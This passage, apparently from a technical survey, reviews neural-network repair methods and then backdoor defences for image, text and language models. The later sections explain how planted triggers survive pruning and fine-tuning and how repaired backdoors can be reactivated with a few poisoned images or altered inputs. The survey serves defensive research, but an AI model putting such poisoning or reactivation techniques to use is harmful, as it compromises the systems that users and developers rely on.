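Low repair rates are understandable here because a random sample mixes many kinds of mistakes. A cat labelled as a dog and a ship labelled as an aeroplane probably need different changes, and a dozen weights allow only a limited number of them. Arachne did much better on mistakes of a single type. For this test, Sohn and colleagues used half of the test images for repair and held out the other half. The rates for cats labelled as dogs were the 83% and 71% already mentioned. For shirts labelled as T-shirts, Arachne repaired 75% of the failures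 in the repair set and 59% of the unseen ones. For the most common confusion between road signs, it repaired 53% and 47%, a difference of one image, since each half had 17 cases.

For the ten most frequent types of mistake, the held-out repair rate averaged 88% of the repair-set rate for CIFAR-10 and 76% for clothing. For the 30 most frequent types, the figures were 79% and 71%. These figures exclude the types that Arachne could not repair at all (three for clothing and five for road signs). The road-sign ratios varied too much to be informative, because most types had fewer than 20 cases.

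The published repair rates may also slightly overstate how many images were corrected. The rate for one road-sign confusion is −8% in the repair set and −15% in the held-out set. A share of corrected images cannot be negative, so the figures appear to be net reductions in one type of error. If so, a cat that the original network labeled as a dog would count as repaired even if the patched network labels it as a frog.

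Sohn and colleagues also used Arachne to repair a text network that had labelled negative tweets about airlines as neutral, and the repair reduced these errors on unseen tweets too. The people who labelled the data were generally confident about the tweets that Arachne corrected and less sure about those it did not. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be tweets on which people would disagree.

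### The comparison with Apricot

Apricot, the whole-model method mentioned earlier, trains additional copies of a network on parts of the training data. When the original network gets an input wrong, Apricot moves its weights towards those of the copies that get it right, then trains the network further. Apricot is designed to raise overall accuracy, so Sohn and colleagues modified it to adjust weights only in response to the targeted mistake. Because it was so slow, they also cut the additional training from 20 passes through the data to five and stopped it early when it made no progress.

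In tests on the three most frequent mistakes of each of five networks, Arachne removed an average of 61.3% of the targeted errors in unseen images, while Apricot removed 10.2%. In the timed runs, Arachne took between 2 and 23 minutes, and Apricot took between 1.5 and nearly 10 hours.

Much of this gap came from the three CIFAR-10 networks, two of which Apricot did not change. The two methods performed similarly on clothing and road signs for every mistake but one. The shortened training may have limited Apricot's results, but the methods also had different strengths. When they targeted the third CIFAR-10 network's most frequent mistake, Apricot raised the network's test accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, while Arachne lowered it to 74.4%.

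The experiment is good evidence that Arachne can remove one type of mistake faster and more thoroughly than a method built to improve overall accuracy. It is weaker evidence for localized repair in general. In their larger comparison, You and colleagues found that methods acting on the whole model corrected more failures than the others.

### Why did gradient descent fail on the same weights?

Sohn and colleagues also used gradient descent to train only the weights that Arachne had selected, with the same images and the same extra weight α on the failures. The targeted errors hardly changed. They attribute this to a rough loss surface, with many small dips that can trap gradient descent but that differential evolution can jump across.

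Sohn and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a difference in step size may be a simpler one. Differential evolution starts with values drawn from the layer's whole range, so it can move a weight a long way at once. Gradient descent starts from the existing values and takes small steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a steady gradient of 0.1, a thousand updates would move a weight by only 0.1. If only a dozen weights can change, such small movements may not alter any answers, even on a smooth surface. Sohn and colleagues do not report the learning rate or the number of updates, so step size remains a plausible explanation.

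A later result shows that gradient descent can make targeted repairs. Ishimoto and colleagues fine-tuned two whole weight matrices of a transformer on a few dozen failures, which repaired somewhat more unseen failures than their own search method did. But fine-tuning could change 4.7 million weights instead of a dozen, so this does not settle why gradient descent failed on the weights Arachne selected. Repeating the original experiment with several learning rates and random starting points would help answer that. If larger steps were enough to repair the failures, roughness would not be needed as an explanation.

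### NeuRecover: using the training history

Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, tried to reduce the damage that the 2019 version of Arachne did to correct answers. Their method compares the trained network with a copy saved one pass through the training data earlier. Between the two, some images have gone from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. NeuRecover selects weights that meet three conditions:

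- The weight changed a lot between the two copies.
- It ranks high in both gradient and forward impact on the images that went from right to wrong.
- It does not rank high in both on the images that went from wrong to right.

NeuRecover then searches for new values with particle swarm optimisation, as the 2019 Arachne did, but its fitness function uses the proportions of repaired and preserved inputs instead of their numbers. It also checks the correctly handled inputs with the largest errors, since these are the easiest to break.

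Tokui and colleagues compared NeuRecover with their own implementation of the 2019 version of Arachne and with retraining from scratch on a dataset that included the new failures. The table shows their results for misclassified cats in CIFAR-10, measured on held-out images. Each cell gives the repair rate, then the break rate.

| Network | NeuRecover | Arachne (2019) | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
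| 8-layer network | 12.4% / 1.8% | 37.6% / 6.5% | 35.9% / 12.7% |
| VGG16 | 4.6% / 0.5% | 33.2% / 3.7% | 17.3% / 4.9% |
| VGG19 | 5.9% / 2.0% | 49.4% / 23.7% | 9.4% / 8.5% |

NeuRecover broke far fewer correct answers than Arachne, but it also repaired far fewer failures. On VGG16, it corrected about 16 of 339 misclassified cats, while Arachne corrected about 113. Tokui and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile when engineers must investigate every new failure, as they might for a safety-critical system.

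The lower break rate came mainly from the change of fitness function, not from the training history, the method's central idea. When Tokui and colleagues dropped the third condition in a test on VGG16 with clothing images, the break rate rose from 1.3% to 2.2%. When they instead restored Arachne's fitness function, the break rate rose to 14.2%, and the repair rate rose from 15.1% to 40.0%. The networks had trained for only ten passes, and VGG19 classified just 58% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so further training might have removed some of these mistakes anyway.

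### Shapley values and a different search

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* presents SHARPEN, which replaces both of Arachne's steps. For localization, it uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide the credit for a joint result among the players. Each player's share is its average contribution to all the groups it could join. SHARPEN treats neurons as the players and estimates their shares because an exact calculation would take far too long.

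One use of SHARPEN is removing a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a network that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. SHARPEN runs an image with the trigger through the backdoored network and a clean copy, finds the layers where the neurons' contributions differ most, and selects the most affected neurons in those layers. It then searches for new values using CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns during the search which values should change together.

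On a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor triggered by a small patch of pixels, SHARPEN reduced the attack's success rate by 99.1% and accuracy by 0.6%. When the same number of neurons were chosen at random, the success rate fell by only 0.5%. The choice of neurons mattered less when the task was to make income predictions fairer across racial groups. SHARPEN reduced the measured unfairness by 91%, while choosing neurons at random reduced it by 36%. Across five fairness tasks, replacing CMA-ES with another search method raised the average reduction from 78% to 87%, but also lowered accuracy somewhat more. Localization had a large effect, as it did for Arachne, and in SHARPEN more than one search method worked with it.

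The backdoor result depends on having a copy of the network from before the attack. A developer who discovers a backdoor will rarely have such a copy, and one who does could restore it instead of repairing the network. The evaluation also leaves out Arachne, so it does not show which method is better. On a larger network, removing the same kind of backdoor reduced accuracy by 11.3%.

### RepTran: more weights in a transformer

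In July 2026, Ishimoto and colleagues published RepTran, which adapts Arachne to transformers. It works on the feed-forward part of the last block, where 3,072 neurons sit between two weight matrices. RepTran scores each neuron by multiplying two measurements: how differently its activity varies on failing and correct inputs, and how active it is on the failing ones. For each weight, it multiplies both Arachne's gradient loss and its forward impact by the attached neuron's score, then averages the two results. It selects the 472 weights with the highest averages and searches for new values with differential evolution.

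Ishimoto and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with 18 sets of failures from two datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The averages on held-out images were:

| Method | Weights changed | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random selection | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Random selection | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

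RepTran repaired more than four times as many failures as Arachne but also broke about seven times as many correct answers. It was faster, taking about eight minutes per repair compared with Arachne's ten.

Most of the improvement came from changing more weights. The Pareto front had limited Arachne to about 11, so Ishimoto and colleagues built a variant that ranks weights by the average of Arachne's two scores and selects as many as the user wants. They compared it with RepTran on each dataset, using four different numbers of weights. RepTran's repair rate was significantly higher in only one of the eight comparisons, with 11 weights on CIFAR-100. With 236 weights or more, the two methods performed similarly, and changing more than 236 added little benefit.

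The two methods often reached these similar results with different weights. The median overlap between their selections, measured as the number of weights selected by both methods divided by the number selected by either, was 0.13. For two sets of 472, that would be about 109 shared weights. Random selection gave poor results, so the choice of weights matters, but many choices seem to work well. This kind of localization finds weights that can be changed to repair the network, rather than the one place where the network is faulty.

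When the network confused one particular class with another, RepTran repaired between 80% and 95% of the unseen cases. When the network mistook images of various classes for the same wrong class, the repair rate was between 14% and 69%. This fits Arachne's difficulty with random failures, since each image in such a group may need a different label.

Changing α from 1 to 10 had no detectable effect on RepTran, although it made a large difference to Arachne. A likely reason is that RepTran's fitness function divides each sum by the number of inputs in it. One of the CIFAR-100 repairs had 19 failures and, if the network was as accurate on the repair set as on the held-out images, about 9,100 correct inputs. If every input has the same loss, fixing one failure offsets breaking about 10 × 9,100 ÷ 19, or 4,800, correct inputs when α = 10, and about 480 when α = 1. At either value, breaking a correct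 input has almost no effect on the search until it has repaired all the failures it can.

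## Can a solver guarantee a weight repair?

A solver can guarantee that a repaired network gives the right answer for every input on a list, and sometimes for every input in a continuous region. The approach resembles constraint-based program repair. The developer specifies the required outputs, and the solver finds weights that produce them. Arachne and RepTran, by contrast, search for weights that score well and may leave some listed failures uncorrected. The solver's guarantee does not cover inputs outside the list or region.

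### The last layer as a linear program

The last layer of a classifier computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. If a repair changes only the last layer, those numbers stay the same for any given image, so the scores are linear in that layer's weights. Requiring the correct label to score highest then gives one linear inequality for each of the other labels. Finding the smallest change that satisfies these inequalities is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

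*Example: two road signs*

Suppose the last layer receives two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and computes these scores:

stop score = v₁ + v₂

speed-limit score = 2v₁

For one stop sign, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 1. The stop score is 3 and the speed-limit score is 4, so the network gets it wrong. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to the two weights in the stop score. If the correct label must win by at least 1, the requirement is:

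2(1 + d₁) + (1 + d₂) ≥ 5, or 2d₁ + d₂ ≥ 2

The smallest total change is d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0. But this patch breaks a speed-limit sign with v₁ = 4 and v₂ = 1, because it raises the stop score from 5 to 9, above the speed-limit score of 8. The developer can prevent this by adding a second requirement:

4(1 + d₁) + (1 + d₂) ≤ 7, or 4d₁ + d₂ ≤ 2

The smallest change that meets both requirements is d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 2. Both signs now get the right label, by a margin of 1.

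The patch also affects signs that are not on the list. The network used to misclassify a stop sign with v₁ = 5 and v₂ = 3, giving it a stop score of 8 and a speed-limit score of 10. The patch raises the stop score to 14, which corrects the error. But it also raises the stop score of a speed-limit sign with v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 2 from 5 to 9, above its speed-limit score of 6, so the network now misclassifies a sign it used to get right. The solver found the smallest change in the weights, which is not necessarily the smallest change in the network's behaviour.

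### PRDNN: earlier layers and whole regions

Earlier layers are harder to repair because activation functions come after them. Suppose a neuron has an input of 1 and a weight of −0.5, and its activation function replaces negative sums with zero. Raising the weight to −0.1 leaves the output at 0, but raising it to 0.5 changes the output to 0.5. The output is no longer linear in the weight, and finding an exact repair can take too long to be practical. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, mention an earlier exact method that could repair only three inputs of a small network even after running for days.

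Their own method, PRDNN, avoids the problem by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy stays unchanged and determines which neurons are active for each input. The second copy computes the answer using those same neurons. Changing one layer of the second copy therefore cannot switch any neuron on or off, so the scores are linear in that layer's weights. PRDNN either finds the smallest patch for the chosen layer of this two-copy network or proves that none exists.

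PRDNN can also repair infinitely many inputs at once. A network with this type of activation function divides its inputs into regions where the output is a linear function of the input. The patch does not move the borders of these regions. If the output meets the inequalities at every corner of a region, it also meets them everywhere inside, so PRDNN only needs to list the corners. For instance, the straight line between a clear image of a digit and a foggy version contains infinitely many images with different amounts of fog. For 100 such lines, 16,024 points were enough to guarantee the right answer everywhere on the lines.

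### Does the guarantee help with unseen failures?

Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how much accuracy rose on unseen inputs similar to the failures and how much it fell on ordinary inputs. Both figures are net changes in percentage points, so they differ from repair and break rates.

The original digit classifier was right on 96.5% of clear digits but only 19.5% of foggy ones. After PRDNN repaired the last layer using the 100 lines, accuracy was 65.5% on unseen foggy digits and had fallen by 5.9 points on clear ones. Repairing the layer before it gave 62.4% on foggy digits and a loss of 2.4 points on clear ones. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 79.5% and a loss of 3.2 points with one learning rate, but 57.2% and a loss of 31.4 points with a higher one. PRDNN was therefore more predictable, but fine-tuning generalized better when the learning rate was well chosen. With only ten lines, PRDNN did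 better than fine-tuning on unseen foggy digits.

On a larger image classifier with 727,626 weights and biases, PRDNN corrected the classification of all 752 photographs in the repair set. It found patches for seven of the ten layers, proved that two could not be repaired and ran out of time on the other. The best patch reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 points, compared with 13 to 15 points for fine-tuning all the weights. This comparison favours PRDNN somewhat, because Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best layer using the same images they used to measure the drop in accuracy. They did not measure generalization, because the photographs had no fault in common.

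The third network advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and it violated a safety rule defined over five input variables. PRDNN could handle regions of at most two dimensions in a network of this size, so the guarantee covered only ten flat slices of the full region. The patch generalized well, correcting 5,176 of 5,466 other violations and breaking none of 5,466 correct answers. However, 290 violations remained, so the repaired network still broke the safety rule. Fine-tuning all the weights corrected slightly more violations, 5,250, but broke 650 correct answers. Fine-tuning either of the last two layers alone corrected all 5,466 violations and lost less than 1% accuracy, but left some errors in the slices that PRDNN had fully repaired.

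Other researchers have tried to avoid the computation that linear regions require. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, sample from a region instead, which gives statistical assurance rather than certainty. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a whole set of inputs around a given one.

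### APRNN and PRoViT: keeping the original network design

PRDNN's two-copy network no longer has the original architecture. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) introduced APRNN, which changes only the existing weights and biases. Instead of using a second copy, it adds constraints on which neurons are active. It can change several layers and repair whole regions, which the user describes by their corners. Tao and colleagues report that it was faster than PRDNN, handled larger problems and generalized better.

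Even APRNN could not handle large vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the transformer design. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) introduces PRoViT, which repairs only the last layer of these networks and changes only the weights for labels that appear in the repair set. For a transformer whose last layer receives 768 numbers and chooses among 1,000 labels, a repair set with 14 labels reduces the number of unknowns from 769,000 to 10,766. PRoViT also requires the correct label to score higher than any label did before the repair, so the network cannot choose a label whose weights were left unchanged. With 700 images, PRoViT reduced the solving time from almost eight hours to under five minutes. The standard method ran out of memory on larger repair sets.

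PRoViT has three variants. The first uses only the linear program. The second fine-tunes the last layer until the network classifies every image in the repair set correctly. Its guarantee comes from checking the result, and it might never finish. The third does one round of fine-tuning and then uses the linear program to correct the remaining failures.

Nawas and colleagues used images with simulated fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness. The table shows their results for one vision transformer, ViT-L/32. Each cell gives the gain in accuracy on unseen images with the same labels and types of corruption, then the loss on ordinary images, both in percentage points.

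| Method | 2,000 repair images | 10,000 repair images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 43.8 / 0.01 | 31.7 / 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 53.4 / 0.22 | 36.2 / 3.24 |
| Fine-tuning, then linear program | 49.1 / 0.08 | 37.8 / 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 24.7 / 76.80 | Timed out |

Fine-tuning all the weights reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary images to about 0.2%. The smaller repair set contained only four of the 1,000 labels, so the network may have learned to always output one of those four. A developer would normally include ordinary images of other classes to prevent this, so the result is weak evidence against retraining in general.

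The tests could also have missed an important side effect. A patch that makes the network favour "traffic light" in fog might also make it apply that label to foggy pictures of other things. Neither test would detect this, because the unseen corrupted images all had labels from the repair set and the images used to measure accuracy loss were uncorrupted. The repair sets were also less varied than their size suggests, because the 10,000 images were altered versions of only 100 photographs.

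The losses were larger on older network designs. On ResNet152, the linear program reduced ordinary accuracy by 11.3 points, and fine-tuning the last layer reduced it by 77.9 points, to almost zero. Nawas and colleagues do not know why last-layer repair works so much better on vision transformers.

### RepTran against PRoViT

Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) compared RepTran with all three variants of PRoViT on their 18 sets of failures. They applied PRoViT to the same feed-forward part of the last block that RepTran changes, so the comparison is between ways of changing the same weights. PRoViT was designed for the classification layer and might perform differently there.

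The table gives the average difference from RepTran on held-out images. These are relative changes, so +10% would raise a repair rate from 50% to 55%.

| PRoViT variant | Repair rate | Break rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | +1% | +22% | +90% |
| Fine-tuning | +10% | +20% | −84% |
| Fine-tuning, then linear program | +5% | −20% | +51% |

The combined variant repaired slightly more failures than RepTran and broke fewer correct answers, but it took longer. The variant that used only the linear program exceeded its 30-minute limit on five of the nine sets from Tiny-ImageNet, the dataset with more labels, and the averages exclude those five sets.

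Ishimoto and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning variant overfits the repair set. Their figures give only limited support for this, because the variant had the highest average repair rate on unseen failures. Although it broke more correct answers than RepTran on average, most of that difference came from very large increases on two of the 18 sets, and it broke fewer on 10 of them.

They also counted the images that one method broke in all five runs and no other method broke. The combined variant had 525 of these and RepTran had 137, which seems to conflict with the break rates. This may be because RepTran's random search breaks different images in each run, and the count leaves those out.

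### A guarantee is only as good as its list

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) extends this kind of repair to language classifiers, changing the layer before the last in two transformers, BERT and DistilBERT. The solver uses a linear approximation of the activation function, so one solution may not be enough. WARP applies each patch, checks the real network and solves again until every listed failure is corrected. As with PRoViT's fine-tuning variant, the guarantee depends on this final check.

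In one experiment, WARP repaired a DistilBERT network that classified reviews as positive or negative. It had to correct the network's labels for 108 sentences altered to mislead it and preserve the labels for 800 ordinary ones. It succeeded on all 908. On 1,207 unseen altered sentences, accuracy rose from 22% to 69%, compared with 50% after fine-tuning all the weights. But the repaired network mislabelled 8.6% of 2,000 other reviews that it had labelled correctly just before the repair.

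When Hsu and colleagues removed the 800 ordinary sentences from the list, accuracy on the other reviews fell to 0.8%. Random guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the patch had reversed almost all of the network's answers. Reversing them satisfied the list because it now contained only mistakes. Accuracy on the unseen altered sentences rose to 79.5%. The network had been right on 20.9% of them just before the repair, so reversing every answer would have given 79.1%. A patch can therefore score well on unseen failures even when it has ruined the network.

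Constraint-based program repair has the same weakness. Angelix, for example, can produce a wrong patch that passes every test. WARP takes the expected answers for ordinary sentences from the existing network, much as program repair tools record the output of the existing program. With 2,400 ordinary sentences on the list, accuracy on the other reviews was 95.8%, but accuracy on unseen altered sentences fell to 64.3%.

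The repair corrected more unseen failures when it was given more examples of the failure. With the usual 800 ordinary sentences, accuracy on unseen altered sentences was 33% using 10 altered sentences and 69% using the full list of 108.

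## Does pruning backdoor neurons remove the backdoor?

Solver-based repair starts from a list of failures. A developer who suspects that a network contains a backdoor usually has no such list, because only the attacker knows the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed a repair that needs only ordinary inputs. It deletes the neurons that these inputs barely activate, then fine-tunes the remaining network. This can greatly reduce how often the trigger works, but the method failed on many backdoors in later tests, and networks that seem repaired can regain the backdoor after a little more training.

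### Removing the quiet neurons

Liu and colleagues consider a user who pays an outside company to train a network. The company could return one that does well on the user's test images but misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. Earlier research had found that some neurons in such a network stay quiet on clean inputs, meaning those without the trigger, and become active when the trigger is present. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks that recognize faces and spoken digits. Their method has four steps:

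1. Run the network on clean inputs and record the average activation, or output, of each neuron.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average, measure accuracy on clean inputs, and repeat.
3. Stop when accuracy has fallen past a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean inputs.

*Example: four neurons*

Suppose a layer has four neurons with these average activations:

| Neuron | Clean images | Images with the trigger |
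|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The user can measure only the middle column. Removing A changes nothing, and removing B disables the backdoor while barely affecting clean images. Removing C lowers accuracy, so the user stops pruning.

Pruning a real network has roughly the same three phases. The first neurons pruned are inactive on every input, the next ones respond to the trigger, and the last ones are needed for clean inputs. The user doesn't have the trigger, so they can't test whether the backdoor still works and can only use the fall in clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

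Liu and colleagues tested three backdoored networks. The first identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The second misclassified spoken digits that contained a noise pattern, and the third misclassified traffic signs with a Post-it note on them. They pruned only the last convolutional layer, where each neuron responds to one pattern anywhere in the input. When they allowed accuracy to fall by at most 4 percentage points, pruning alone reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

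### How localized is the repair?

The backdoor's success rate dropped sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. In the speech network, this layer has 256 neurons with 3,456 weights each. Pruning 68% of the neurons would delete 174 neurons and about 600,000 weights, whereas Arachne changes about a dozen weights and RepTran changed 472.

The comparison exaggerates the effect on the network's behaviour, because many of the deleted neurons were inactive, and removing a neuron that outputs zero for an input cannot change the network's answer to that input. The ranking finds neurons that the network does not need for clean inputs, rather than the backdoor itself, and the method works if the backdoor neurons are among them. Unlike GenProg and Arachne, Fine-Pruning has no failing cases to compare with the passing ones. Its repair is confined to one layer, but it also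 removes neurons in that layer that are not responsible for the fault.

### What the fine-tuning added

The table shows how often the backdoor still worked after each treatment.

| Network | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-tuning also recovered the accuracy lost in pruning. After both steps, accuracy on clean inputs was at most 0.2 points below its original level, and for traffic signs it was 2.4 points above.

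Liu and colleagues explain why fine-tuning alone often fails. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean input, the gradient for its weights is also zero, so gradient descent doesn't change them. This explanation fits the speech and traffic-sign results, but not the face network, where fine-tuning alone was enough.

The repair restored most of the network's accuracy on traffic signs with the trigger, a Post-it note. The attacker wanted any wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues defined the attack's success, the remaining 29%, as the proportion of the network's accuracy that the trigger destroys. The repaired network was right on about 62% of signs with a note, compared with 87% of clean signs. Before the repair, it was right on less than 1% of signs with a note.

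Fine-Pruning makes a localized deletion and then retrains the whole remaining network. The speech result suggests that neither step could replace the other.

### When the neurons are not quiet

Pruning alone fails when clean and planted behaviour share neurons, because it cannot remove one without damaging the other. This overlap also occurs in networks with standard backdoors. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed single filters, the groups of weights that make up a convolutional layer. Removing some filters both weakened the backdoor and made the network worse on clean images.

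In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) tested Fine-Pruning, which Garg had co-developed, on nine networks with a wider range of backdoors than the 2018 paper. They counted a defence as successful if it reduced the attack's success rate to below 20%, and Fine-Pruning did so for only one of the nine. It failed on a face network with a sunglasses trigger, the type of backdoor it had removed completely in 2018. Veldanda and Garg had trained this network with different settings, and its backdoor neurons were also active on clean images. After Fine-Pruning, the trigger still worked 96% of the time.

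The original result therefore depended on how the attacker happened to train the network. A defender receives the network already trained and cannot control this.

### Other ways to choose the neurons

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, did almost the opposite of pruning quiet neurons and removed the neurons with the highest peak activations. On a traffic-sign classifier, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 81.6% to 48.4% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Pruning more aggressively reduced the success rate only to 43.0% and increased the accuracy loss to 5.5 points.

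A more successful approach was to look for neurons that are easily disturbed. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, changed every neuron's weights and bias by up to 40%, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks then made more mistakes than a clean network did, and they usually gave the attacker's chosen label even though no image contained the trigger. This is probably because the changes activate backdoor neurons that normally stay inactive on clean images.

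Their method, ANP, gives each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It then adjusts the masks to minimize this sum:

α × loss on clean images + (1 − α) × loss on clean images after the worst disturbance

With α = 0.2, ANP mostly emphasizes resisting the disturbance. It then removes every neuron whose mask has fallen below 0.2 and does not fine-tune the remaining weights. Unlike Fine-Pruning, it can remove neurons from any layer.

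Wu and Wang compared the methods on CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of backdoor, giving each method the same 500 clean images. The averages were:

| Method | Backdoor success rate | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.6% | – |
| ANP | 1.2% | 1.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights, lower learning rate | 12.4% | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning all weights, higher learning rate | 3.0% | 7.0 |

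This result favours localized repair. Against one of the attacks, ANP removed 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons (about 5%) and reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.5%. Fine-tuning with the higher learning rate disabled the backdoors nearly as well but reduced accuracy far more. However, the test was hard for retraining, because 500 images are very few for training a network with 11 million weights. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that a modified form of fine-tuning, called super-fine-tuning, outperformed other defences.

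The choice of layer to prune can matter more than the number of neurons removed. In a small network for handwritten digits, Wu and Wang disabled a backdoor almost completely by removing two neurons from the second layer, and accuracy remained at 99.0%. Removing 150 neurons from a later layer left the backdoor with a 4.4% success rate and reduced accuracy to 92.5%.

ANP can also fail without the defender noticing. When Wu and Wang searched more thoroughly for the worst disturbance, using ten steps instead of one, one attack's success rate after the repair rose from 0.5% to 31.3%. So many neurons now looked suspicious that ANP could no longer pick out the ones behind the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than before, so a defender without the trigger would not have noticed the problem. Wu and Wang recommend tuning the settings on a known attack.

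### What happens in larger comparisons?

Researchers who introduce a new defence usually report good results, but they choose the attacks, datasets and settings themselves. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 11,492 combinations of attack and defence under common conditions, using four image datasets and four network designs. Most defences weakened the backdoors without a large loss of accuracy, but they did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset with the most images and classes, than on the other three. The results of ANP and two other pruning methods also depended strongly on their settings, although Wu and Wang had described ANP as fairly insensitive to them.

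When an attack fails, the repaired network can also still give the image a different wrong label. Wu, Chen and colleagues therefore measured how often the repaired networks correctly labelled images with the trigger. The gap between how often the attack failed and how often the label was correct grew with the number of classes and was largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), a still larger study, tested 16 removal methods against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments. The defender had a small set of clean images and no examples of the trigger. Many methods gave some protection, but their performance varied considerably between settings. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones. Years of research had thus improved results on particular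 attacks but had not produced a method that a defender could rely on against an unknown attack.

### Suppressed backdoors can return

All these studies test whether the trigger works immediately after repair. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network had really lost the backdoor. The study took repaired networks in which the trigger rarely worked and trained them for five more passes through 1,000 images. A few of these images contained the trigger and had the attacker's label.

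The backdoors came back. In networks repaired with ANP, the attack success rate recovered by about 82 percentage points on average. Retraining with a fine-tuning method called FST was no safer, and the rate recovered by about 85 points.

Training any network on images with a trigger might teach it a backdoor, so Min and colleagues used a control. They gave the same training to networks that had never had a backdoor, and the success rate stayed low. The repaired networks must therefore have kept something that made the backdoor easy to relearn. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the internal activity of networks before and after repair. Much of the activity associated with the backdoor remained, even when the trigger no longer changed the answer.

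One kind of repair that lasted was fine-tuning the backdoored network on correctly labelled images that contained the real trigger. When Min and colleagues did this, the attack's success rate fell to 1.3% and rose only to 2.2% after the further training. Defenders normally lack these failing inputs. Clean images do little to complete a partial repair, just as Yu and colleagues found that tests of existing behaviour do little to complete a partial fix in program repair.

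To see how far each repair had moved a network from its original state, Min and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights:

mixed weight = (1 − t) × backdoored weight + t × repaired weight

The network is fully repaired at t = 1 and has its original backdoor at t = 0. After most repairs, the success rate climbed above 20% once t fell below 0.5. After the repair with the real trigger, the rate stayed low until t fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of each weight came from the backdoored network.

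They used this finding to design a more durable repair, PAM, which estimates what the trigger looks like and trains the network against it. At each step, PAM computes the gradients at weights slightly closer to those of the backdoored network, where the backdoor is stronger. After the same further training, the backdoor's average success rates were between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the dataset and network. PAM lowered accuracy by about two points on most of the CIFAR-10 networks and about five on Tiny ImageNet. Because PAM changes all the weights, these results are evidence for better retraining rather than for localized repair.

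It matters in practice whether a backdoor can return, because developers often fine-tune a network again for a new purpose. If an attacker can add a few images to the new training data, the backdoor may return even if the repair passed every test. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors by altering the inputs, without changing any weights, although they needed access to a repaired network to work out the alterations.

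### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations cover networks that process text and tables as well as images. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compared several ways of choosing which parts of a language model to prune. Pruning made the trigger less effective but did not remove the backdoor. In one set of tests, the trigger changed the model's answer 41.7% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 31.7% after the best pruning method, with almost no difference in accuracy. In another set, the figures were 35.4% and 28.1%.

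*CatBack* (2025) tested Fine-Pruning on transformers that make predictions from tables of data. The defence usually failed to remove the backdoor, even after pruning up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers and fine-tuning for five passes over the data. It succeeded on one of the two network designs when the task had two classes and relatively little data. It failed on a large dataset, possibly because the harder task left the network with fewer spare neurons.

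The broadest recent assessment is the final report of TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes surgical removal of a backdoor without damage to normal performance as "an unsolved scientific problem". The methods examined can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that a repaired network is clean.

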